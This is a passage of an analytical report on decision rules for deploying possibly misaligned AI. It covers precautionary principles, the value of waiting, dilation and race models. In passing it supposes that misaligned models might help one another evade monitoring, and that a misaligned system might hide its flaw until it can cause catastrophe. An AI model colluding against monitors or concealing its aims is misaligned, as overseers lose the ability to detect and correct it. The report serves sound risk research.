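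Small risks don't always add up as quickly as in the example. If each of the 20 models independently had a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 9.5%. If they all shared one flaw, so that either all or none would cause a catastrophe, that chance would stay at 0.5%. Companies that use similar training methods may well produce models with similar flaws. Models could also interact, such as by helping one another evade monitoring. A regulator would then need to assess them together under any sensible rule, so this drawback of the threshold rule may be smaller for AI than for chemicals that don't interact.

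Minimax regret can cause a similar conflict, as in the earlier example of the two identical projects.

### Stewart's theorems

Boyer-Kassem doubted that anyone could extend Peterson's theorem to outcomes that people can't compare. Stewart has since extended both of Peterson's theorems to such outcomes. In Stewart's versions, the chooser doesn't have to rank all the options, only identify which options on a given list are acceptable. Two options can both be acceptable because they are equally good or because nobody can tell which is better, and the theorems apply in both cases.

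The chooser doesn't need to rank every pair of events by likelihood either. With a set of priors, one event counts as at least as likely as another if it is at least as likely under every prior in the set. This is enough to rank the options in the deployment example, because p is always larger than 0.08p, so full deployment is more likely than limited deployment to end in catastrophe at every prior from 0.001 to 0.25. A defender of precaution therefore can't escape the theorems just by pointing out that no credible prior exists.

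Stewart's first theorem concerns a strict rule for choosing between two options. If one is more likely than the other to lead to catastrophe, it is unacceptable. If they are equally likely to do so, both are acceptable. The rule conflicts with the principle that an option improves when a better outcome becomes more likely and a worse one correspondingly less likely.

For example, suppose two models each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. Model A has a 1.5% chance of causing a million deaths and a 0.5% chance of causing human extinction. For model B, the two percentages are swapped. Under the strict rule, both are acceptable because their total risks are equal. But model A is clearly better, and the principle about better outcomes makes it the only acceptable choice.

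Stewart acknowledges that a defender can escape this theorem by dropping the clause about equal risks and using other considerations to break ties. But under the remaining clause, a developer would still have to accept a 2% chance of extinction to avoid a 2.1% chance of a million deaths, which is an odd result. A rule for AI deployment should therefore distinguish between catastrophes of different sizes, or count only the very worst outcomes as catastrophes.

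The second theorem concerns the rule with δ. Stewart's trade-off condition requires only that there be at least one pair of options, X and Y, with these features:

- X and Y have the same possible outcomes, exactly one of which is catastrophic.
- None of the outcomes is negligibly unlikely under either option.
- Y is sufficiently more likely than X to lead to the catastrophe.
- Y is nevertheless acceptable in a choice between the two.

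The proof is short. Let C({X, Y}) be the set of acceptable options when the choice is between X and Y. The trade-off condition requires this set to include Y for at least one such pair. But Y is sufficiently more likely than X to lead to catastrophe, so the precautionary rule requires the set to contain only X, which is a contradiction. The proof doesn't use transitivity, dominance or any general ability to compare outcomes.

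The proof is so short that it is hard to dispute, but it also shows that the two premises are nearly direct opposites. The rule forbids every trade-off of a certain kind, and the condition requires at least one of them to be acceptable. Stewart describes the condition as weaker than Stefánsson's, and in most respects it is, since it concerns a single pair of options and doesn't require anyone to rank them. But it is stronger in one respect, because the increase in risk has to be large enough to trigger the precautionary rule. Stefánsson's condition allows each increase to be smaller, and the conflict arises only when transitivity links many of them together.

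### What a defender can still deny

A defender of precaution could accept small trade-offs and reject every large one. This avoids Stewart's second theorem but not Stefánsson's, so the defender would have to give up transitivity and explain how to choose when every option is worse than another.

One could also reject even small trade-offs. Stefánsson finds this too implausible to discuss at length, but it is more reasonable if Gardiner's conditions hold and the developer cares very little about gains above a guaranteed minimum. Few ordinary benefits could then make up for a greater risk of catastrophe.

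A defender could also limit the principle to cases where nobody can judge which option is more likely to lead to catastrophe. Stefánsson accepts that his theorems don't apply to such complete ignorance, or to dangers that nobody has thought of. But the limited principle wouldn't cover the choice between full and limited deployment, which is the kind of choice that people want a precautionary rule for.

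Whether the rule applies also depends on the size of δ. In the deployment example, full deployment is riskier than limited deployment by about 0.09 points at the lowest prior and by 23 points at the highest. If δ is one point, the difference exceeds δ at some priors but not at others, so Stewart's version of the rule doesn't apply. If δ is 0.05 points, the difference exceeds δ at every prior, and the developer must reject full deployment. A regulator could therefore get a definite answer by choosing a small δ, but the rule would then block many releases with large benefits.

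Finally, a defender can apply expected utility and precaution in sequence, either in the order used by the two-step rule Stewart suggests or in the reverse order.

### Putting catastrophe first

In 2021, the philosophers Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches proposed a rule that gives avoiding catastrophe absolute priority. Stefánsson (2024) describes it in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*. It is called "lexical" because it works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. The chooser prefers option B to option A if either of these holds:

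- c(B) < c(A), so that B has the lower probability of catastrophe.
- c(B) = c(A), and B has the higher expected utility when only ordinary costs and benefits count.

This rule avoids the cycles in the example of the 20 releases because the regulator would refuse the first release. It satisfies all the standard axioms of expected utility except continuity, which implies that any outcome, however bad, is worth risking if the chance of something better is high enough. Bartha and DesRoches think people may reasonably reject this when the outcome is a catastrophe. Without continuity, the Archimedean condition doesn't hold either.

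In the deployment example, the developer wouldn't need a credible prior for misalignment. If limited deployment has an 8% chance of catastrophe when the system is misaligned, withholding has the lowest risk at every prior above zero, so the developer withholds. If the loss of 80 is certain but not catastrophic, the developer chooses limited deployment, as noted earlier.

However, the rule doesn't always favour withholding. Steel and Bartha extended it to several catastrophic risks in *Trade-offs and the precautionary principle* (2023). When the catastrophes are equally bad and more than one can happen, the developer minimises the expected number of catastrophes. Suppose full deployment has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe through misalignment but lowers the chance of a catastrophic pandemic from 5% to 1%. The expected number is 0.03 with full deployment and 0.05 without it, so the developer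 deploys. But when both options risk catastrophe, the developer again needs to know how likely misalignment is. If the probability were 6%, it would withhold.

The main problem with the lexical rule is that any difference in catastrophic risk, however small, outweighs any ordinary benefit. A developer would have to withhold a model that could cure most cancers if releasing it raised the probability of catastrophe by one in a billion. Two real options hardly ever have exactly the same risk of catastrophe, so ordinary benefits would rarely affect the developer's decision. Harsanyi made much the same objection to maximin.

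Adding a limit is the obvious remedy, but Stefánsson's earlier results then apply. If the developer treats differences below one in a million as ties, a long series of releases can again lead to circular preferences. If the developer instead ignores total risks below one in a million, it has to judge all the releases together.

The lexical rule also requires a line between catastrophes and lesser harms. Stefánsson's example is a government deciding whether to impose a lockdown during a pandemic. Suppose the government considers it catastrophic if x patients need intensive care. Its experts agree that without a lockdown there will be at most x − 1 such patients, and it decides that the economic gain from avoiding a lockdown outweighs the harm. Then the least trustworthy expert arrives and predicts x. If the government gives this prediction any chance of being right, then under the rule no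 economic gain can justify avoiding a lockdown, although one more patient makes little difference to society as a whole.

An AI regulator would have the same problem if it used California's definition of a catastrophe, which covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The regulator could accept a risk of injuring 50 people for a large enough benefit, but never a risk of injuring 51. Making the line vague doesn't help much. If one more victim never turns an acceptable harm into a catastrophe, the regulator can accept one extra victim at a time until the total is clearly catastrophic. It must then prefer the option it started with. Stefánsson argues that a vague line leads either to circular choices like this or to paralysis, where no option is permissible.

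Human extinction may be an exception, because extinction could differ in kind from near-extinction. A developer who applied the lexical rule only to extinction would have a much clearer line to follow. However, the developer would then treat a disaster that killed a billion people as an ordinary harm, and would accept any chance of one to make extinction even slightly less likely.

Bartha and DesRoches defend their rule mainly as a faithful model of precautionary reasoning in real cases, but also as a practical tool. When probabilities and utilities are too vague for a reliable expected utility calculation, they think a simple rule that gives priority to avoiding catastrophe may work better than invented numbers. Stefánsson accepts that this could be true even for some extremely important decisions. The practical defence is most convincing when the options differ greatly in catastrophic risk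 and only modestly in benefits. It is least convincing for a choice between two similar versions of a model, where the developer might give up most of the benefits because of a difference in risk too small to measure.

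## Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

So far, this report has treated deployment as one final choice. In practice, the developer can often study the system for longer and decide later. How much it gains by waiting depends on whether it could undo a release that turned out badly.

### Severity and irreversibility

Severity is how bad an outcome is, and irreversibility is whether a later decision could undo it. A company that publishes the weights of a small model can never get them back, even if the model is harmless. A model that scrambles a large bank's records might stop payments across a country, but the bank could restore the records from backups.

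The −1000 in the payoff table measures how bad it would be to fully deploy a misaligned system, but not whether a developer who discovered the problem a month later could still prevent most of the harm. This omission matters only if the developer expects to learn something and can choose again.

### Quasi-option value

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that the chance to learn is a reason to put off an irreversible decision. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, illustrates the idea with a tract of land that an owner can preserve or develop in each of two periods. Development is permanent. The owner won't know how valuable the preserved land will be in the second period until that period starts.

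Cost-benefit analysts, including Fisher by his own account, used to replace the unknown future value with its average and compare the options once. This undervalues preservation, because an owner who preserves the land can still develop it if preserving it turns out to be worth little. The difference, called quasi-option value, is the average payoff from choosing after learning the facts minus the best average payoff from choosing before. It is never negative and doesn't depend on a dislike of risk.

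Suppose the developer can only deploy fully or withhold, and the probability of misalignment is 5%. Deploying now has an expected utility of 45. If the developer waits and learns the truth, it deploys an aligned system and withholds a misaligned one, for an expected utility of 95 before counting the delay. If it learns nothing, it deploys anyway and gets 45. The delay reduces utility by 10 in both cases. If the chance of learning the truth is q, waiting has an expected utility of 35 + 50q, so it beats deploying now only if q is above 20%.

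| Probability of misalignment | Best choice without waiting | Gain from learning the truth for certain | Waiting pays if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Deploy | 1 | Never |
| 5% | Deploy | 50 | 20% |
| 9.1% | Either | 91 | 11% |
| 25% | Withhold | 75 | 13% |

Information is worth most near the threshold probability, where the developer is most likely to choose wrongly. The sceptics, who put the probability of misalignment at 0.1%, wouldn't accept this delay even for a certain answer. At a probability of 25%, the developer would otherwise abandon the model, so waiting preserves the chance of releasing it.

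The value of q depends on what the developer does with the time. Suppose it uses the delay to run an audit that 95% of aligned systems pass. If only 5% of misaligned systems pass, the audit raises expected utility from 45 to about 88, which far outweighs the 10 lost by waiting. If 90% of misaligned systems pass, the audit adds only 0.25. Delaying a release to repeat an uninformative audit therefore gains the developer almost nothing, even if it looks cautious.

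OECD's *Quasi-option value* warns against counting quasi-option value as a separate benefit. This value comes from comparing the options properly, with waiting as one of them, so a regulator who has made that comparison shouldn't add extra value for caution. The chapter also reports a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but ordinary questions about the forests' value mattered considerably more. The same could easily be true of AI, because the verdicts in the deployment example depend heavily on the size of the loss.

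### When a recall would work

The calculation assumes that discovering misalignment after a release is useless. Suppose instead that the developer is equally likely to learn the truth whether or not it has released the system, and that a recall would prevent half of the loss of 1000. Deploying now is worth 45 + 25q, and waiting is better only if q is above 40%. If a recall would prevent at least 80% of the loss, waiting is never better. The possible harm is equally severe in each case, but the argument for delay weakens as the harm becomes easier to reverse.

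The case for waiting also assumes that delay offers the same chance to learn as deployment. Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive over time whether or not anyone developed the land. If an AI developer could learn about its system only by deploying it, delay would teach the developer nothing. Companies that favour gradual release often make a similar argument. The argument works for faults that ordinary use would expose, but a misaligned system that is waiting for a better opportunity may reveal itself only by causing the catastrophe.

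### Whether more uncertainty justifies more caution

In the example, better prospects of learning always favour waiting, because a developer that has deployed irreversibly cannot act on what it learns later. The result is less clear when people choose how much of something to do now and can adjust later.

In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) study a product that may be toxic. People consume some now and some later, and the damage depends on the total that has built up. Research in between may reveal how toxic it is. The question is whether people who expect better research should consume less now than people with the same beliefs who expect to learn nothing.

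In 1980, the economist Larry Epstein gave a general test for whether people should consume less today when they expect better information about a danger later. Consuming a little more today changes how well off people can expect to be later, by an amount that depends on what they then believe about the danger. Better information makes those later beliefs more spread out. People should consume less today if this spread worsens the average effect of extra consumption, and more if it improves it. De Lara (2009), in *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"*, calls Epstein's result the most practical tool available, but says its conditions are hard to connect to people's underlying preferences.

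In Gollier and colleagues' model, better research has two opposite effects on how much people consume now. They can expect to manage the product more efficiently, which makes them better off in future and encourages them to consume more now. But their later exposure will vary more, because they will consume a lot after good news and little after bad news, which encourages them to consume less now as a kind of saving.

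The second effect is stronger only if people's prudence is more than twice their risk aversion. Prudence measures how strongly people respond to a riskier future by saving. If their relative risk aversion is constant, its coefficient must be below 1 to meet this condition. Published estimates of it range from 0.1 to 100. Growiec and Prettner considered 1.5 realistic. At that value, people who expected better research would consume more of the product now, unless irreversibility changed their decision. So a planner can be very unwilling to risk extinction, as theirs was, and still not become more careful when expecting better research.

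This model represents irreversibility as a limit on how fast people can get rid of the accumulated product. In one simulation with a coefficient of 0.5, the prospect of good research cut present consumption from 10 to 4 without the limit, and to less than 2 with it. With a coefficient of 2, the limit and the preferences had opposite effects, and better research could either raise or lower present consumption overall.

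Even the condition on prudence isn't always enough. It determines whether better information leads to more caution for a common family of utility functions, for small risks, and for risks with only two possible levels of damage. Gollier and colleagues prove that for any utility function outside that family, there is a case in which better information leads to less caution.

These results apply best to AI harms that build up with use. For example, a company might gradually hand its research over to a model that could have a hidden flaw, and could cut back if better tests exposed one. The prospect of those tests might justify using the model either more or less in the meantime. The results also apply only to uncertainty that people expect to reduce, so they give no reason to wait to a developer who is very unsure about misalignment and expects to be just as unsure next year.

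### Waiting with a set of priors

A developer with priors from 0.001 to 0.25 can also choose to wait. Suppose again that a delay reduces the payoff by 10 and gives the developer a 50% chance of learning the truth. If it learns nothing, it can still deploy or withhold.

Under maxmin expected utility, the developer would withhold if it had to choose now, because the lowest expected utility of deploying is −175. If it can wait, it does, because waiting, and withholding if no answer comes, has a lowest expected utility of 27.5. Under E-admissibility, deploying now and waiting are both acceptable, because deploying is best at priors below 2% and waiting is best above that. The option to wait rules out withholding for good, since waiting has a higher expected utility at every prior in the set, but it doesn't resolve the disagreement between the sceptics and the concerned group.

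Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, distinguishes what information is worth to someone who follows a particular decision rule from the range of values it has under the different priors. Here, learning the truth for certain would be worth 75 to a developer who uses maxmin expected utility, while its value under the different priors runs from 1 to about 91. Iskandar shows that the value under a rule can even fall outside the range across priors. E-admissibility and maximality give no single value unless the developer adds a way of choosing among the acceptable options.

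Iskandar also proves that perfect information never has negative value under maxmin expected utility. Partial information can have negative value because it can leave the developer less certain than before.

### When evidence widens the range

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that someone with a single prior who maximises expected utility never expects to lose by looking at free evidence. The result does not hold for sets of priors because of dilation, in which the range of probabilities widens whatever the evidence shows. In the earlier audit example, the range widened whether the system passed or failed.

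Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, give an example in which someone flips a coin twice. You know that each flip has a 50% chance of heads, but you know nothing about how the flips are related. The second might always match the first, or always differ from it. Once you see the first flip, whether it is heads or tails, the chance of heads on the second could be anything from 0 to 100%.

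Something similar could happen during a delay. Suppose everyone agrees on a 5% probability of misalignment, so the developer would deploy for an expected utility of 45. A free test will show whether the system has an internal feature found in half of such systems. Nobody knows how the feature relates to misalignment. The probability of misalignment could be 10% with the feature and zero without it, or the reverse, or anything in between.

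After either result, the probability of misalignment ranges from zero to 10%. The lowest expected utility of deploying is then −10, so a developer using maxmin expected utility withholds. The developer knows this before the test, and would give up almost 45 units of utility to avoid it, because withholding yields 0 and deploying without the test yields an expected 45. But under any single assumption about how the feature and misalignment are related, the test can't lower expected utility and could raise it by up to 5.

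This loss is much larger than the 0.1 in the earlier audit example. The remedy is again a binding plan to deploy whatever the test result, which is just as hard to defend to a regulator. *When Ignorance is Bliss* (2014) describes the same problem for someone predicting an event whose chance they know to be close to 0 or 1. An observation can leave them without that knowledge whatever the result, so they would predict much better by ignoring the observation.

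Rules that allow several acceptable choices fare somewhat better. Bradley and Steele (2016) show in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* that a version of maximality can permit someone to pay to avoid free evidence but never requires it. In the example, deploying and withholding would both be acceptable after the test. The developer can't predict which it will choose, so the rule permits it to run the test or skip it. Bradley and Steele think this is good enough and that no rule for imprecise probabilities does better. A regulator might still object to a rule that lets a company pay to avoid free evidence.

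One defence of dilation is that the evidence only reveals uncertainty that was already there. Constantinos Goutis made this point in a published comment on Wasserman and Seidenfeld's paper. The defence is correct about the example, where the agreed 5% hid complete ignorance about the feature, but it doesn't explain why the developer should give up an option worth 45 under every prior it started with.

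In practice, a developer should find out what a test result would mean before relying on it. Suppose researchers established that the feature never makes misalignment less likely, but not how much it raises the risk. The range would no longer widen in both directions. The developer would deploy if the feature was absent and withhold if it was present, and the lowest expected utility of this plan would be 22.5. Under maxmin expected utility, the developer would still prefer to skip the test, so it would need a reasonable idea of the size of the effect as well as its direction.

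### Losses that delay makes permanent

Delay can also do irreversible harm, such as the deaths of patients whom a withheld medical model would have saved. When both choices risk irreversible harm, as in the earlier table with a catastrophe on both sides, irreversibility gives no general reason to prefer withholding.

These losses add to the harm of waiting. At a 5% probability of misalignment, learning for certain whether the AI is misaligned is worth 50, so a delay that loses more than 50 is not justified, however good the research. A short delay with a good chance of producing an answer may be justified despite the lives lost, but a long delay with little chance of one is not. Bostrom reached a similar conclusion using a model in which the best pause lasted from months to a few years.

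Precautions can also be hard to reverse. De Lara cites several economists who pointed out that money spent on protecting the environment is often sunk. A country that builds expensive pollution controls can't get its money back if the pollution proves harmless. The OECD chapter describes global warming as a case where both acting and waiting have irreversible effects. Waiting for better science saves money that governments could never recover, but it lets the warming continue.

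A rival may also release an equally useful and equally dangerous system while the developer waits. Society then gets the same expected utility of 45 as if the developer had deployed, and whatever the developer learns comes too late. If the chance of this is r, waiting is worth 35 + 50q(1 − r). When r is 50%, the developer needs a 40% chance of learning the truth (q), instead of 20%, for waiting to be as good as deploying. When r is above 80%, waiting is worse than deploying even if the developer is certain to learn the truth.

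### Racing to deploy first

Competition can also make companies deploy when they would all be better off waiting. Gollier and Treich (2003) argue that precautionary policies are unlikely to emerge in a competitive economy. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models an extreme case, a two-player race to deploy artificial general intelligence.

The first to deploy, the leader, pays a cost I. With probability π the system is aligned and creates a prize V, of which the follower gets a share S. Otherwise the system is misaligned and each player loses D. The probability π rises with the time spent on safety research. The payoffs are:

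- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it cancels out when the player compares the two. Leading is better whenever V is above I/[(1 − 2S)π], a threshold that doesn't include D. Tan's main result is therefore that a worse catastrophe does nothing to deter a player from deploying first.

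The leader may deploy even at an expected loss, because following would be worse. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". For example, suppose the chance of misalignment is 5%, the cost I is 10, and the winner takes the whole prize.

| Condition | Smallest prize if each player would lose 1,000 | Smallest prize if each would lose 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading is better than following | 10.5 | 10.5 |
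| Leading has a positive expected payoff | 63 | 537 |
| The two players gain overall | 116 | 1,063 |

With a prize of 100 and a loss of 10,000, leading has an expected payoff of −415, compared with −500 for following, so each player tries to deploy first. Disagreement about the probability of misalignment also has little effect on the incentive to lead. As that probability rises from 0.1% to 25%, the prize needed to make leading attractive rises only from 10 to about 13. Over the same range, with a loss of 1,000 each, the prize needed to make deployment worthwhile for both players together rises from 12 to 680.

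One of Tan's two proposed remedies would make the leader alone liable for an extra 2D if its system is misaligned. As Tan acknowledges, nobody could post collateral for twice the cost of global ruin, so this remedy suits smaller disasters better. Under the formula, the leader pays the extra amount only if its system is misaligned, but under the proposal it would forfeit its collateral for deploying without independent safety certification, whether or not harm followed. The remedy can therefore work only as well as the certifier can tell aligned systems from misaligned ones.

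The other remedy is to share the prize. In the example with a loss of 1,000, neither player would deploy too early if the follower were guaranteed about 45% of it.

The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that if one player holds back, the other will deploy an equally dangerous system anyway. If there is instead a 10% chance that the rival would also hold back, then with a loss of 10,000, the prize needed to justify leading rises from 10.5 to 63, and it now grows with the size of the catastrophe. Tan compares only leading with following, and leaves valuing the option to wait to future research. The model therefore shows what happens if restraint can't reduce the danger, but it doesn't establish that assumption.

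Tan describes a more hopeful RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint can be stable when the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of being first, because neither player gains by breaking it. Tan attributes the difference to the RAND model covering the choice of whether to start racing, while his covers a race already under way. It is not obvious which model better describes companies that release a new AI model every few months and could slow down between releases.

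The players in Tan's main model also have identical beliefs about safety. If a player thinks its own system has a 95% chance of being aligned and its rival's only 90%, the expected loss from catastrophe no longer cancels out when it compares winning with losing. With a loss of 1,000, deploying first seems to spare that player an expected loss of 50, so it would race even if the prize were worth nothing. If both players think this way, as the heads of rival companies may, fear of catastrophe speeds up the race. A player who thought its rival's system was safer would instead have a reason to let the rival win.

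More information doesn't necessarily help. Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm the race while both players are far from success, but to set off a sprint once one learns that the other is close. *Irreversible Failure Reverses the Value of Information* (2026) argues more generally that when failure is permanent and people are only just avoiding it, more precise information can prompt actions that cause a collapse.

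Tan also recommends erring on the side of delay, because the benefits lost by waiting are "recoverable and finite" while the worst result of early deployment is ruin. The losses may be finite, but they aren't all recoverable, since people who die during the delay can't get back the benefits they missed.
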